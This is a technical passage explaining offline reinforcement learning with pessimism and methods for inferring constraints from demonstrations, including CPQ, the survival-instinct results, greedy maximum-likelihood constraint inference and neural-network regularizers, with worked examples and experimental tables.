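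The idea is still in use. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that ends a simulated run when the run reaches an uncertain state-action pair. It shows that this is equivalent to planning with an absorbing state like MOReL's, except that the state gives a reward of 0 instead of a large negative reward. How strongly that deters the agent depends on the other rewards. In a task that penalizes every step for the time it takes, ending the run with a reward of 0 would be attractive.

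### Marking unfamiliar actions as unsafe

While these methods make unfamiliar actions look unrewarding, *Constraints Penalized Q-Learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) makes them look unsafe. Its data record both a reward and a cost at each step and include some unsafe attempts. The goal is to maximize reward while keeping the total cost below a known limit l.

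Xu and colleagues argue that enforcing the cost limit can conflict with keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour. If half the data come from a reckless driver, a policy that resembles the data will be partly reckless. But removing the reckless trips may also remove the only recordings of some useful and safe manoeuvres.

Their algorithm, constraints-penalized Q-learning (CPQ), learns one function for future reward, Q_r, and another for future cost, Q_c. It trains the cost function with an extra term that raises the cost of unfamiliar actions:

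$$\min_{Q_c}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\big(Q_c(s,a)-\text{cost target}\big)^{2}\right]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a\ \text{unfamiliar}}\left[Q_c(s,a)\right]$$

A neural network trained to reproduce the recorded actions detects which of the policy's actions are unfamiliar. When CPQ then updates the reward function, it treats any next action whose estimated cost is over the limit as worth nothing:

$$\text{reward target}=r+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\left[\mathbf{1}\{Q_c(s',a')\le l\}\;Q_r(s',a')\right]$$

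The indicator **1** is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Since rewards are never negative, 0 is the most pessimistic value. In their experiments, Xu and colleagues set the limit at 30 and aimed to raise the cost of unfamiliar actions to about 45.

"Constraints Penalized Q-Learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning" tests CPQ on three simulated robots, with a limit on the total torque in the joints to protect the motors. Half the data came from a safe policy with low rewards, and half from an unsafe policy with high rewards. CPQ earned more reward than the other offline methods tested while staying within the limit. Sometimes it stayed well below the limit because the detector misclassified familiar actions as unfamiliar, so the robot earned less reward than it could have.

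The inflated costs also make the learned function hard to interpret. An estimate of 45 could mean that an action would strain the motors, or only that it was not in the data, so an engineer could not use the estimate to tell which actions were dangerous.

### Pessimism as a hidden constraint

CPQ is designed to forbid unseen actions. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) shows that sufficiently pessimistic algorithms do much the same without an explicit constraint.

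In the example of the bridge, road and hill path, suppose everyone in the data took the road, and someone then reversed the rewards by mistake, making the hill path worth 8, the road 4 and the bridge 2. A pessimistic learner would still take the road, because it has no data on the hill path and gives it a very low value. If the data had included a few trips over the hill, the learner would have followed the false reward and taken the hill path.

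Li and colleagues define a cost that depends only on the data:

$$c_D(s,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } D(s,a)=0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the CMDP of maximizing reward while keeping the expected total of this cost at zero. This is the forbid-the-unseen rule with a hard constraint.

The proof uses the fact that the data can't distinguish between two reward functions that differ only outside the support. One function that agrees with the data is r − λc_D, which subtracts a large penalty λ for every unsupported step. A pessimistic algorithm has to do well under all these functions at once, including this one. Let K be the expected discounted number of unsupported steps that the learned policy takes. If the policy does at most ε worse under the penalized reward than the best policy that stays inside the data,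 then

$$K\ \le\ \frac{\varepsilon+G}{\lambda}$$

where G is how much more ordinary reward the learned policy earns than that supported policy. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, G can't exceed 20. If ε is negligible and λ is 2,000, K is at most 0.01.

The resulting policy accounts for what happens after each action. Simple imitation can choose a recorded action that leads to a state where the recordings stop, perhaps because a supervisor intervened. A pessimistic learner avoids that action if it can, because it would have no supported action to take next. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct and prove it for MOReL and several other algorithms, but not for CQL or CPQ.

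If the data cover only safe states and some safe policy can stay within the data's support, a sufficiently pessimistic learner with enough data will stay in safe states with high probability, whatever reward it receives. The people who produced the data need not have acted safely, because the unsafe parts can be deleted. Safe demonstrations meet the first condition without deletion when the constraint is a set of forbidden states. The second condition can fail if the demonstrations reach a state from which they show no way to continue.

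The first condition can also fail when the rule limits an average, as in CoCoRL's driving example. If the law allows speeding in up to 20 percent of steps, demonstrations from lawful drivers will include many speeding steps. Every speeding step is then inside the support, so a learner rewarded for arriving sooner can speed all the time without leaving it. CoCoRL would detect this violation because it compares totals.

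### Sixteen thousand agents and three wrong rewards

Li and colleagues used five offline algorithms to train about 16,000 agents, including those used for tuning. They replaced the true reward with zero, with random numbers between 0 and 1, or with its negative. The main tests used simulated robots that have to move forward quickly. The table gives results for ATAC, one of the algorithms the theorem covers. A score of 100 corresponds roughly to an expert and 0 to random actions.

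| Data | Score of recorded behaviour | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mediocre policy | 44.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, expert policy | 108.5 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
| Hopper, varied replay data | 15.0 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Half-cheetah, mediocre policy | 40.7 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Half-cheetah, mediocre and expert policies | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

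The hopper is a one-legged robot, and its recordings end when it falls. In the data from the mediocre policy, longer recordings therefore tend to have higher scores, a pattern that Li and colleagues call length bias. An agent that tries to stay within the data has to stay upright, which in the recordings mostly involves moving forward. The recorded policy lasted 457 steps on average, while an agent trained with ATAC on a reward of zero lasted almost the full 1,000.

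Pessimism works with expert data for a simpler reason. If the experts always acted nearly optimally, a policy that stays within the data must do the same.

The replay data come from many policies that found ways to stay upright without moving well. ATAC still beat the recorded behaviour with all three wrong rewards, but it did much better with the true one. Half-cheetah episodes never end early, so every recording has the same length and a slow run survives as long as a fast one. With wrong rewards, ATAC scored close to the mediocre policy and, on the mixed data, well below the average of the recordings. More varied data, which can help a learner with the right reward, can therefore hurt it when the reward is wrong.

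CQL did much worse on some of these tests. On the mediocre data for a two-legged walker, its score fell from 81.4 with the true reward to 2.0 with zero reward, while ATAC's fell from 86.8 to 76.6. Lowering the values of unfamiliar actions does not necessarily keep the agent inside the data over a whole episode.

The agents trained with wrong rewards had other help. Li and colleagues removed the moments of falling from the hopper and walker data when they used wrong rewards, because an agent could otherwise have stayed within the support by falling over. They also tuned the strength of the pessimism for each dataset and reward by running the agents in the simulator and checking their true scores. A designer who didn't know the true reward and had no simulator couldn't do this.

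Robot-arm tasks gave similar results. Each of the 15 tasks, such as pushing an object or opening a door, had a dataset of 110 runs. ATAC and another provably pessimistic algorithm, trained with the wrong rewards, generally matched or beat simple imitation. In the pushing task, imitation succeeded 19 percent of the time and ATAC 27 to 48 percent, depending on which wrong reward it was given. Li and colleagues had marked the runs that reached the goal so that the goal counted as a place where the agent could stay forever. They note that the original recordings would not generally favour success in this way.

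### Removing unsafe data

Another test was closer to the problem of learning from safe demonstrations. Li and colleagues took 16 datasets from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated navigation tasks with hazards, and deleted every step with a non-zero cost. They trained ATAC on the remaining data, with the true reward and no information about the cost limit, and compared it with the best specialized safety algorithm for each dataset, which was given all the data and the limit.

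| Tasks | ATAC on filtered data: cost as a multiple of the limit | Best specialized algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Button (four datasets) | 0.82 to 1.25 | 1.35 to 1.60 |
| Push (four datasets) | 0.51 to 0.96 | 0.40 to 1.07 |
| Goal (four datasets) | 0.94 to 2.30 | 0.78 to 1.31 |
| Circle (four datasets) | 2.79 to 5.96 | 0.69 to 2.53 |

ATAC stayed within the limit on nine of the 16 datasets and the specialized algorithms on seven, which is impressive for such a crude filter. But ATAC clearly failed on the circle tasks, and it also ended well over the limit on one of the goal tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that the circle data make safe policies hard to learn, since other algorithms struggled too. But the best specialized algorithm had a much lower cost than ATAC on all four circle datasets, so the difficulty of the tasks doesn't fully explain the failure. Deleting a step that incurs a cost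 leaves the steps just before it in the data, and some of those may lead to places with no safe way out.

Even the good results fall short of what the theorem guarantees under ideal conditions. The limit was a total cost of about 34 per run, so ATAC's best result, 0.51, means a total cost of about 17. The agent took some costly steps, although the training data contained none. Neural networks only approximate the support, and the theorem does not account for the difficulty of finding a policy that stays inside it.

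### Limits of pessimism

In general, no offline algorithm can make up for missing coverage. Jin and colleagues prove that, for any such algorithm, there are tasks and datasets where the expected loss is at least a fixed fraction of the total uncertainty along the best policy's path. This lower bound matches PEVI's guarantee except for the factor β.

A pessimistic learner may also choose badly when no supported action remains. Unlike a strict ban, a penalty still lets the traveller act when the road floods. But PEVI gives every untried route the same minimum value, so its choice between the bridge and the hill path would be arbitrary.

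Too much pessimism wastes potentially useful data. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* notes that pessimistic policies avoid poorly covered regions even where the true value might be high. If the penalty is too small, the original overestimates return. The proofs tie the size of the penalty to the uncertainty in the estimates, but a neural network's uncertainty is hard to measure. The most direct way to check the penalty is to let the agent act, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

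Pessimism also preserves bad behaviour in the data. If every recorded driver follows too closely, keeping a safe distance is an unsupported action, and the penalty discourages it. Li and colleagues warn that social biases in a dataset can persist for the same reason. Changing the reward may not correct them, because a learner that is robust to wrong rewards also responds less to a corrected one. The designer has to change the data, by removing the bad behaviour or recording better behaviour.

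## Choosing the smallest explanation in finite problems

A minimal-constraint learner permits everything in the nominal model and adds a prohibition only when the demonstrations would otherwise be surprising, whereas a pessimistic learner stays close to what the data support. Scobee and Sastry turned the minimal-constraint idea into an algorithm for problems small enough that a computer can list every state and action.

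Likelihood alone would forbid everything undemonstrated, so the algorithm needs a limit on what it prohibits. A designer could supply a short list of plausible constraints, but would already need a fair idea of the rule. Alternatively, the learner could search all possible constraints and penalize each for its size, counting each prohibited state, action or feature as one unit. Scobee and Sastry's nine-by-nine grid has 81 squares, eight moves and three features. These 92 units combine in about 5 × 10²⁷ ways, too many to search, so the algorithm considers the units one at a time and stops early.

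### One prohibition at a time

Each candidate constraint prohibits a single state, action or feature. Banning a state closes one square, while banning an action, such as a diagonal step, applies in every square. Banning a feature applies wherever the feature occurs, such as on every stretch of wet floor. The learner discards any candidate that any demonstration violates.

For each remaining candidate, the algorithm calculates the share of trips on which a maximum-entropy demonstrator, acting in the nominal model, would trigger it if nothing prevented this. The usual calculation for such agents gives the expected number of visits to each state, which can count the same trip more than once. If one agent in ten enters a square and stays for five steps, the expected number of visits is 0.5, but a ban on the square would rule out only 10 percent of trips. Scobee and Sastry's version steps forward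 through the task and tracks which trips have already triggered each candidate, so no trip counts twice.

The algorithm adds the candidate with the largest share, recalculates how the agent would behave under the enlarged constraint, and repeats. When every demonstrator takes the road, the algorithm adds the bridge first, because an unconstrained traveller would usually take it.

### When to stop

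The stopping rule uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution predicts outcomes drawn from another. It is zero when the two match and grows as the first assigns lower probability to the outcomes that occur. Here it compares the demonstrated trajectories with those the model predicts. For the road trips, the divergence is 2.13 without any constraint and 0.018 with the bridge banned.

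A prohibition that removes a share p of the behaviour expected under the current model lowers the divergence by −ln(1 − p) and raises the log-likelihood per demonstration by the same amount. The algorithm stops when no remaining candidate would lower the divergence by more than a set threshold. Scobee and Sastry mostly used a threshold of 0.1, which means a prohibition must remove at least 9.5 percent of expected behaviour. Forbidding the bridge lowers the divergence by 2.11, well above this threshold. The algorithm leaves the hill path open because forbidding it would lower the divergence by only 0.018.

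The algorithm still allows the hill path because its reward is so much lower than the road's. When only one undemonstrated route is left, an algorithm with a threshold of 0.1 forbids it unless its reward is at least 2.25 lower than the demonstrated route's. If the hill path's reward were −6 instead of −8, the algorithm would forbid it after a single road trip.

The rule gives an odder result if every demonstrator takes the bridge. The bridge is the best route, so no hidden constraint is needed to explain the choice. But the road then has a share of 11.9 percent and a drop of 0.127, and the algorithm forbids the road just because nobody took it, even though it is designed to find a minimal constraint.

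Scobee and Sastry chose the KL divergence because the probability of a whole set of demonstrations depends on how many there are, even when the model fits each one equally well. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* averages the log-likelihood over trajectories for the same reason. The same threshold then works for datasets of any size, but the drop doesn't reflect how much evidence there is. The hill path stays open even after a million road trips, although one bridge trip is enough to close the road. Extra demonstrations help only when one violates a candidate constraint and so eliminates it.

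We can therefore calculate how often a permitted option would be banned by bad luck. If an option sits exactly at the threshold d and the model of the demonstrators is otherwise right, the chance that N independent demonstrations all miss it is e^(−dN).

| Threshold | Share of behaviour a ban must remove | Missed by 1 demonstration | Missed by all 10 | Missed by all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 percent | 99 percent | 90 percent | 37 percent |
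| 0.1 | 9.5 percent | 90 percent | 37 percent | 0.005 percent |
| 0.5 | 39 percent | 61 percent | 0.7 percent | almost never |
| 2 | 86 percent | 14 percent | almost never | almost never |

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference* calls setting the threshold arguably the most critical step, and gives 0.01 to 2 as the effective range in the literature. A threshold of 0.01 bans almost anything unseen, while a threshold of 2 bans only what nearly everyone would otherwise have done.

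Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021), in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, suggest a way to restore the missing information. Once the algorithm has picked a candidate, the learner can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the ban is real:

$$P(\text{ban}\mid N\text{ trips})=\frac{P(\text{ban})}{P(\text{ban})+(1-p)^{N}\,\big(1-P(\text{ban})\big)}$$

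(The published version has a minus sign in the denominator, which must be a misprint, since it can give probabilities above 1.) If a candidate just over the 0.1 threshold starts with a 10 percent chance of being forbidden, one demonstration raises that probability to only 10.9 percent, but the greedy algorithm would already have added the ban. The ban becomes more likely than not after 22 demonstrations. The formula assumes at most one unknown constraint. Stocking and colleagues note that the calculation quickly becomes intractable without that assumption.

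### What the greedy search guarantees

Choosing prohibitions that remove as much probability as possible is a version of the maximum coverage problem. In that problem, someone has a collection of overlapping sets and must pick a fixed number of them so that together they cover as much as possible. Here each set contains the trajectories that one prohibition would remove, and each trajectory counts in proportion to its probability. No known method solves every large case quickly, but taking the best remaining set at each step comes reasonably close. Scobee and Sastry show that, after i steps, the algorithm has removed at least a fraction

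$$1-\left(\frac{i-1}{i}\right)^{i}$$

of the probability that the best choice of i prohibitions would remove. This is 100 percent for one prohibition, 75 percent for two and 70 percent for three, and it never falls below 63 percent.

The guarantee covers only how much probability the prohibitions remove, so they may still be the wrong ones. Suppose nobody took any of six equally attractive routes. Banning Y would remove three of them, banning Z would remove the other three, and banning X would remove four, two from each group. The algorithm bans X first and then Y. Together these remove five routes, while Y and Z would have removed all six. If the algorithm then adds Z, the ban on X no longer explains anything, but the algorithm never withdraws a prohibition, so X stays banned even though it may be safe.

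### What "smallest" can mean

Researchers use "minimal" for several different properties of a constraint. One is the number of prohibited elements. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with three regions that a demonstrator's path avoids. Only the middle region explains why the path takes extra steps, so a learner looking for the fewest prohibitions keeps that one. They write the objective with an explicit penalty:

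$$\max_{C}\ \log P(\text{trajectories that } C \text{ removes})-\alpha|C|$$

Here |C| is the size of the constraint and α is the penalty for each element. For travellers who take the road, any α above 0.0025 leaves the hill path open. As written, though, the formula can never return an empty constraint, because a constraint that removes nothing gives the logarithm of zero.

Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, also count elements, but they use the reward to decide which ones are needed. A move that the expert never makes violates the constraint only if making it once, and then following the expert, would earn more than the expert does. They call other unused moves non-critical and leave them out of the constraint. This definition avoids forbidding moves that the expert skipped only because it preferred others. But it assumes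 that the expert optimizes perfectly, so skipping a slightly worse option never counts as evidence of a constraint.

A constraint can also be small because it is simple to describe. "No bridges" is a short rule even if it forbids hundreds of bridges. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) describes unsafe regions as combinations of simple shapes such as boxes. It shows that if the real hazard needs two boxes but the learner assumes one, evidence of danger at two distant points leads the learner to treat the whole box between them as unsafe. On a grid, unsafe cells at (1, 1) and (5, 5) would produce a box of 25 cells, 23 of which might be safe. If the hazard is one box, the same assumption lets the learner find all of it from two opposite corners. Chou and colleagues used a looser kind of simplicity in their tests, preferring unsafe sets with smooth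 boundaries.

Someone who has to act under the constraint may care more about how much it reduces the reward they can earn. If the demonstrators are perfect optimizers, every constraint that explains their choice leaves that choice as the best one available, so all of these constraints reduce the reward on the demonstrated task by the same amount. The amounts differ on other tasks.

These meanings can lead to different constraints from the same recordings. Suppose three equally quick routes cross a river by bridges A, B and C, and the routes over A and B both pass through the market square. Every demonstrator takes a slower road, and none crosses any of the district's twelve bridges. The learner will later make 100 other trips, some of which use these bridges or the square.

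| Explanation | Places forbidden | Rules needed to state it | Other trips that need a detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market square and bridge C | 2 | 2 | 42 |
| All bridges | 12 | 1 | 60 |
| Bridges A, B and C | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The ban on the market square and bridge C covers the fewest places. The ban on all bridges is the simplest to describe, and the ban on A, B and C disrupts other trips the least, assuming every detour is equally disruptive.

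Scobee and Sastry's algorithm picks the candidate that removes the most expected behaviour, rather than using any of these measures. If "bridge" is among the features, the algorithm starts by banning all twelve bridges, since this removes the three quick routes and any slower ones that use another bridge. If one demonstrator had crossed a bridge other than A, B or C, the algorithm could not ban all twelve, and would instead close the market square and then bridge C. It would not find the third explanation in either case, even if A, B and C were the only bridges closed for repairs.

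Every useful prohibition lowers the logarithm of Z(C), which is also the value of the demonstrated task to a maximum-entropy agent, counting both its reward and its freedom to choose. By choosing the most informative prohibition, the algorithm therefore picks the one that lowers this value the most, not the least. Its constraints still stay small because the candidates are small and the search stops early.

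For this reason, the size of the candidates matters a great deal. Stocking and colleagues advise making them equal, because a larger region can "explain away" more of a demonstrator's odd behaviour. Scobee and Sastry count it as a strength that their method ranks states, actions and features on a single scale. The scale is convenient, but it gives a feature that covers twelve places an advantage over any one of those places. A penalty on the number of units wouldn't correct this, because the feature also counts as one unit.

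### The grid world and the obstacle

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on simulated trips from left to right across their nine-by-nine grid. The reward was the negative of the distance travelled. Two further features, labelled green and blue, occurred when the agent acted from certain squares. The true constraints included a feature, actions and individual squares. Given 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, the algorithm selected constraints of all three types, and they agreed with the true ones.

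The method never inferred the ban on the diagonal step up and to the left, which agents heading right hardly ever want, and more demonstrations of the same trip could not change this. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference* notes that, in general, banning an unvisited state on a good route produces a large drop, especially if there are few ways around it, while banning one in a remote corner produces almost none. The method is therefore best at finding the constraints that most affected the demonstrators, which may not be the ones that matter most on the learner's next task.

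Scobee and Sastry then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, testing each combination on ten independent sets of demonstrations. They measured false positives as the proportion of selected constraints that were not real. False positives increased with lower thresholds and decreased with more demonstrations, as the calculation of bad luck above predicts. At a threshold of 0.1, there were few false positives once there were enough demonstrations, and the selected constraints still predicted behaviour well.

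*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference* found similar trends using the same greedy search, but its learner also had to infer the rewards. False positives were most common with a single demonstration, and a threshold of 2 produced the fewest in a five-by-five grid. In another test, some demonstrators liked grass and others liked rocks, but all of them had to avoid water. With a threshold of 0.05, about 13 percent of the states that the algorithm forbade were actually allowed, and it missed between 4 and 5 percent of the states that were actually forbidden, averaged over 50 datasets. Some of the states it wrongly forbade were ordinary tiles that neither group had any reason to visit.

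In Scobee and Sastry's other test, sixteen volunteers walked across a room to a fixed goal, going around an obstacle on the floor. The researchers divided the floor into cells one foot square and inferred the reward from recordings of people making the same walk without the obstacle. The nominal model therefore described the room without the obstacle, so any inferred constraint should represent something new. Only individual cells were candidate constraints.

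The algorithm located the obstacle in the middle of the room but marked only some of its cells. Marking these already made the others unlikely destinations, so banning the others too would have lowered the divergence very little. The omission is harmless for someone repeating the walk, but it would matter more for a robot that approached the obstacle from another side.

The algorithm also forbade three cells that were not part of the obstacle, which is not surprising with only sixteen volunteers. If each volunteer counts as one independent choice, there is a 20 percent chance that all of them would miss a permitted cell at the 0.1 threshold, and the room had many cells. People may also have kept some distance from the obstacle, which the algorithm could only represent as a larger obstacle. Scobee and Sastry point out that a lower threshold might recover the missing obstacle cells but could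 also add more false ones. No threshold is sure to fix both errors, because the algorithm ranks cells by how much expected behaviour they would remove, and a false cell can rank above a true one.

### Chance and continuous movement

The calculations so far assume that actions have predictable results. Scobee and Sastry's appendix suggests a correction for actions with random results, based on how people select recordings. If a careful driver skids into a forbidden area, nobody will offer that trip as a safe demonstration. The demonstrations therefore underrepresent unlucky outcomes, so the correction removes those outcomes from the model's predictions and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

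McPherson and colleagues change the model of the demonstrator but keep the greedy search. A single backward pass through the task calculates, for every candidate, how much banning it would shrink the exponentiated value of the starting state, and the search picks the candidate with the greatest shrinkage. Computing time grows with problem size at the same rate as in the original method. It is still hard to know when to stop adding constraints. In their grid test, a threshold would have had to fall between the gain from the fifth constraint, which was true, and the gain from the sixth, which was false.

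Stocking and colleagues apply the search to continuous movement by dividing the possible states into cells. Their main example is a pendulum, whose state is its angle and speed. From the centre of each cell, they simulate each possible push for a fixed time and record where the pendulum ends up. They also record every candidate region it passes through on the way, since otherwise the model could miss a forbidden region that the pendulum crosses between time steps.

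After nine demonstrations with different starting points and goals, the true constraint usually ranked among the five most likely of 100 equal-sized candidate regions. This helps a person who can check a shortlist, but a greedy algorithm adds whichever candidate ranks first, even if it is wrong. In a harder test, with a pendulum that could also change length, the true region did not line up with the candidates. After five demonstrations and about five minutes of computing on a single processor core, the top two candidates matched it closely.

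Stocking and colleagues hope to use the method on people with lower back pain. A patient who struggles to stand up from a chair may be avoiding certain joint positions because they hurt or because the joint can't reach them, and the inferred constraint could help a clinician find the cause. A shortlist would work well here, since the clinician could examine each suspected joint before choosing a treatment.

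## Regularizing neural networks toward the least restrictive constraint

Scobee and Sastry's greedy search requires a list of possible constraints, which is impractical for most robots because they are too complicated. A simulated ant robot that researchers often use has 113 numbers in its state and eight motors, so dividing each quantity into just ten intervals would give 10¹²¹ state-action cells. A neural network doesn't require a list because it can score any state and action it receives as input. But the greedy search kept its constraints small by adding one at a time and stopping early, whereas training a network changes all its scores together, so the preference for small constraints has to come from the training objective.

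### A network that scores actions as permitted

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, train a network whose output ζ(s, a) lies between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted). The score of a trajectory, ζ(τ), is the product of the scores of its steps, so one forbidden step rules out the whole trajectory. The average log-likelihood of N demonstrations becomes

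$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[r(\tau_i)+\log\zeta(\tau_i)\big]-\log\int e^{r(\tau)}\,\zeta(\tau)\,d\tau$$

where r(τ) is the trajectory's total reward and θ stands for the network's parameters. This is the earlier maximum-entropy formula with a score in place of a yes-or-no condition, and the integral is a graded version of Z(C).

No one can compute that integral for a walking robot, but training needs only the direction in which to adjust θ, which has a simpler form:

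$$\nabla_\theta L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta\log\zeta(\tau_i)-\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\zeta(\tau)\big]$$

Here π is the policy of a maximum-entropy agent that obeys the current scores. The first term raises the scores of what the demonstrators did, and the second lowers the scores of what the learner does. The learner can estimate the second term by running its policy in a simulator, so it doesn't need the equations of the robot's dynamics.

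Training alternates between the policy and the network. The policy first learns to maximize the known reward while keeping its expected cost, 1 − ζ(τ), within a budget. An adjustable multiplier weights the cost against the reward and rises while the policy is over budget. The network then updates its scores using the new policy's trips. In the bridge example, the first policy takes the bridge, the network lowers the bridge's score, and the next policy takes the road.

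The network's outputs never quite reach 1, so every policy would exceed a budget of exactly zero. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the usual remedy of setting the budget slightly above zero. Even then, the outputs must be very close to 1 on long trips. If each step of a 1,000-step trip scores 0.999, the whole trip scores only 0.37. For the trip's cost to stay below 0.01, the steps must average about 0.99999.

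Training a new policy for every update would be slow, so Anwar and colleagues reuse each policy's trips for up to ten updates. They reweight each recorded step by how much its score has changed, and stop early if the new scores imply a policy too different from the one that made the trips. Removing either the reweighting or the early stopping worsened the results in a test with the half-cheetah, a two-legged robot.

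### How the penalty moves the boundary

The likelihood still rewards the network for forbidding whatever nobody demonstrated. To counter this, Anwar and colleagues subtract a penalty:

$$\delta\sum_{\tau\ \text{demonstrated or sampled}}\big|1-\zeta(\tau)\big|,\qquad 0\le\delta<1$$

The penalty is summed over the demonstrations and the trips sampled from the learner's policy, and each trip adds more to it the further its score falls below 1. This is meant to make the network choose the fewest constraints that explain the data. The weight δ is 0.5 for two tasks and 0.6 for a third.

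A small calculation shows what the weight does. Suppose each trip contains at most one doubtful place, with score z, and every other step scores 1. The demonstrators pass through the place on a share e of their trips, and the learner on a share l. If the penalty uses averages instead of sums, as in the survey by Liu and colleagues, training pushes z by

$$\frac{e-l}{z}+\delta\,(e+l)$$

The first part comes from the likelihood and the second from the penalty. A score near 1 stays there as long as

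$$\frac{l}{e}<\frac{1+\delta}{1-\delta}$$

Without a penalty, the network lowers the score of any place the learner visits more often than the demonstrators did. With δ = 0.5, it lowers the score only if the learner goes there more than three times as often.

Now let the doubtful place be a car's distance from the centre of its lane. Suppose that among the recorded drivers each extra 10 centimetres is half as common, while for the less careful learner each extra 20 centimetres is half as common. The network begins to lower its scores at these distances:

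| Weight δ | How many times as often the learner must visit | Distance where scores begin to fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20 cm |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 32 cm |
| 0.5 | 3 | 52 cm |
| 0.6 | 4 | 60 cm |
| 0.9 | 19 | 105 cm |

The recorded drivers were safe at all these distances, so every cut-off in the table is a false prohibition. The greedy search could not make this mistake, because it never forbids anything in the demonstrations. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result with highway recordings, where the method of Anwar and colleagues gave high costs to more of the states that the drivers had visited than the paper's own method did.

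The penalty helps much less with behaviour that nobody demonstrated. When e is zero, the push on the score is l(δ − 1/z), which is negative for every δ below 1. A weight of 0.5 halves the initial push against both the hill path and the bridge but doesn't reverse it. As δ approaches 1, this idealized network comes to permit everything the demonstrators did and still lowers the score of anything else the learner tries. This is the forbid-the-unseen rule, although the penalty was supposed to produce a minimal constraint.

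This happens because the penalty for a prohibition is proportional to how often the learner breaks it, so forbidding a route that the learner hardly ever takes adds very little to the penalty. A penalty on the number of forbidden places would increase by the same amount for the hill path as for the bridge. It could leave the hill path allowed, because forbidding that path raises the likelihood so little.

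In practice, the hill path may stay permitted because the learner rarely goes there. Anwar and colleagues set the bonus for random behaviour to zero in their experiments, so once a policy has settled on the road, the network has few hill trips to learn from. The hill path's score then depends on how the network extrapolates from other places. The network can also permit positions beyond a real limit by extrapolating from the last demonstrated position, and a higher regularization weight makes this more likely.

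The results suggest the learned constraints were loose enough to be useful. Two robots, the half-cheetah and the ant, earned reward for covering distance in any direction, but a hidden rule barred them from the region more than 3 units behind the start, where moving was easier. The method matched the expert on both robots, as did a baseline adapted from imitation learning that adds the logarithm of a classifier's score to the reward.

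The two methods differed when the researchers transferred the ant's constraint to a point-shaped robot that had to move in a circle and to an ant with two disabled legs. Both robots reached expert-level performance with the constraint from Anwar and colleagues' method. With the baseline's constraint, they never broke the rule but earned less reward than robots trained without any constraint, so the baseline had forbidden too much. For the point robot, the researchers had retrained the constraint network using only the ant's position as input, which also prevented the network from forbidding unfamiliar leg postures.

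### Other ways to limit a learned constraint

The penalty on 1 − ζ is an L1 (sparsity) penalty, which grows in proportion to the cost. Researchers have tried several alternatives, which differ in what they penalize and where they act.

| Regularizer | What it penalizes or limits | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity (L1) term | Total cost | Demonstrated and sampled trips |
| Variational prior | Departure from a prior belief about each score | State-action pairs in the data |
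| Policy entropy | Predictable behaviour by the learner | The policy, and the constraint only indirectly |
| Restricted class | Excludes constraints of the wrong form | Everywhere |
| Soft cost budget | Demonstrators' average cost above a limit | Demonstrations |
| Activity term | Values far from the constraint's limit | Demonstrations |

Only the restricted class directly affects places where neither the demonstrators nor the learner go.

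The variational prior comes from Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, variational inverse constrained reinforcement learning (VICRL), gives each state-action pair a probability distribution over possible scores instead of a single score. The network outputs two positive numbers that define a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. Training maximizes

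$$\mathbb{E}_q\big[\log P(D\mid\phi)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\phi)\,\|\,P(\phi)\big)$$

where φ is the score, q is the network's distribution for it and P(φ) is the prior, chosen before training. The KL divergence increases as q moves away from the prior. Suppose the designer chooses Beta(9, 1), which has a mean score of 0.9. A network that reverses this and outputs Beta(1, 9) pays 21.7 nats. A network that keeps the mean at 0.9 but is ten times as certain, with Beta(90, 10), still pays 0.8. The sparsity term has no such charge for unjustified confidence.

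An agent can be cautious even when the prior is permissive. VICRL samples several constraints from its distribution and makes the policy satisfy all of them, so the agent tends to avoid places where the constraint is uncertain.

Policy entropy changes which trips the network is trained on. If two equally good safe roads lead to the goal and the demonstrators split evenly between them, a learner that always takes the left road uses it twice as often as they do. In the calculation above, the network would then lower the left road's score for any δ below one third. A bonus for randomness makes the learner split its trips too, which removes this false prohibition. For this reason, Baert and colleagues expect stronger entropy to leave a minimal set of forbidden pairs. Kim and colleagues had the opposite concern, that a random policy makes every undemonstrated state worth forbidding. Both effects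 are real, and which one is stronger depends on how many of the unvisited options are as good as the demonstrated ones.

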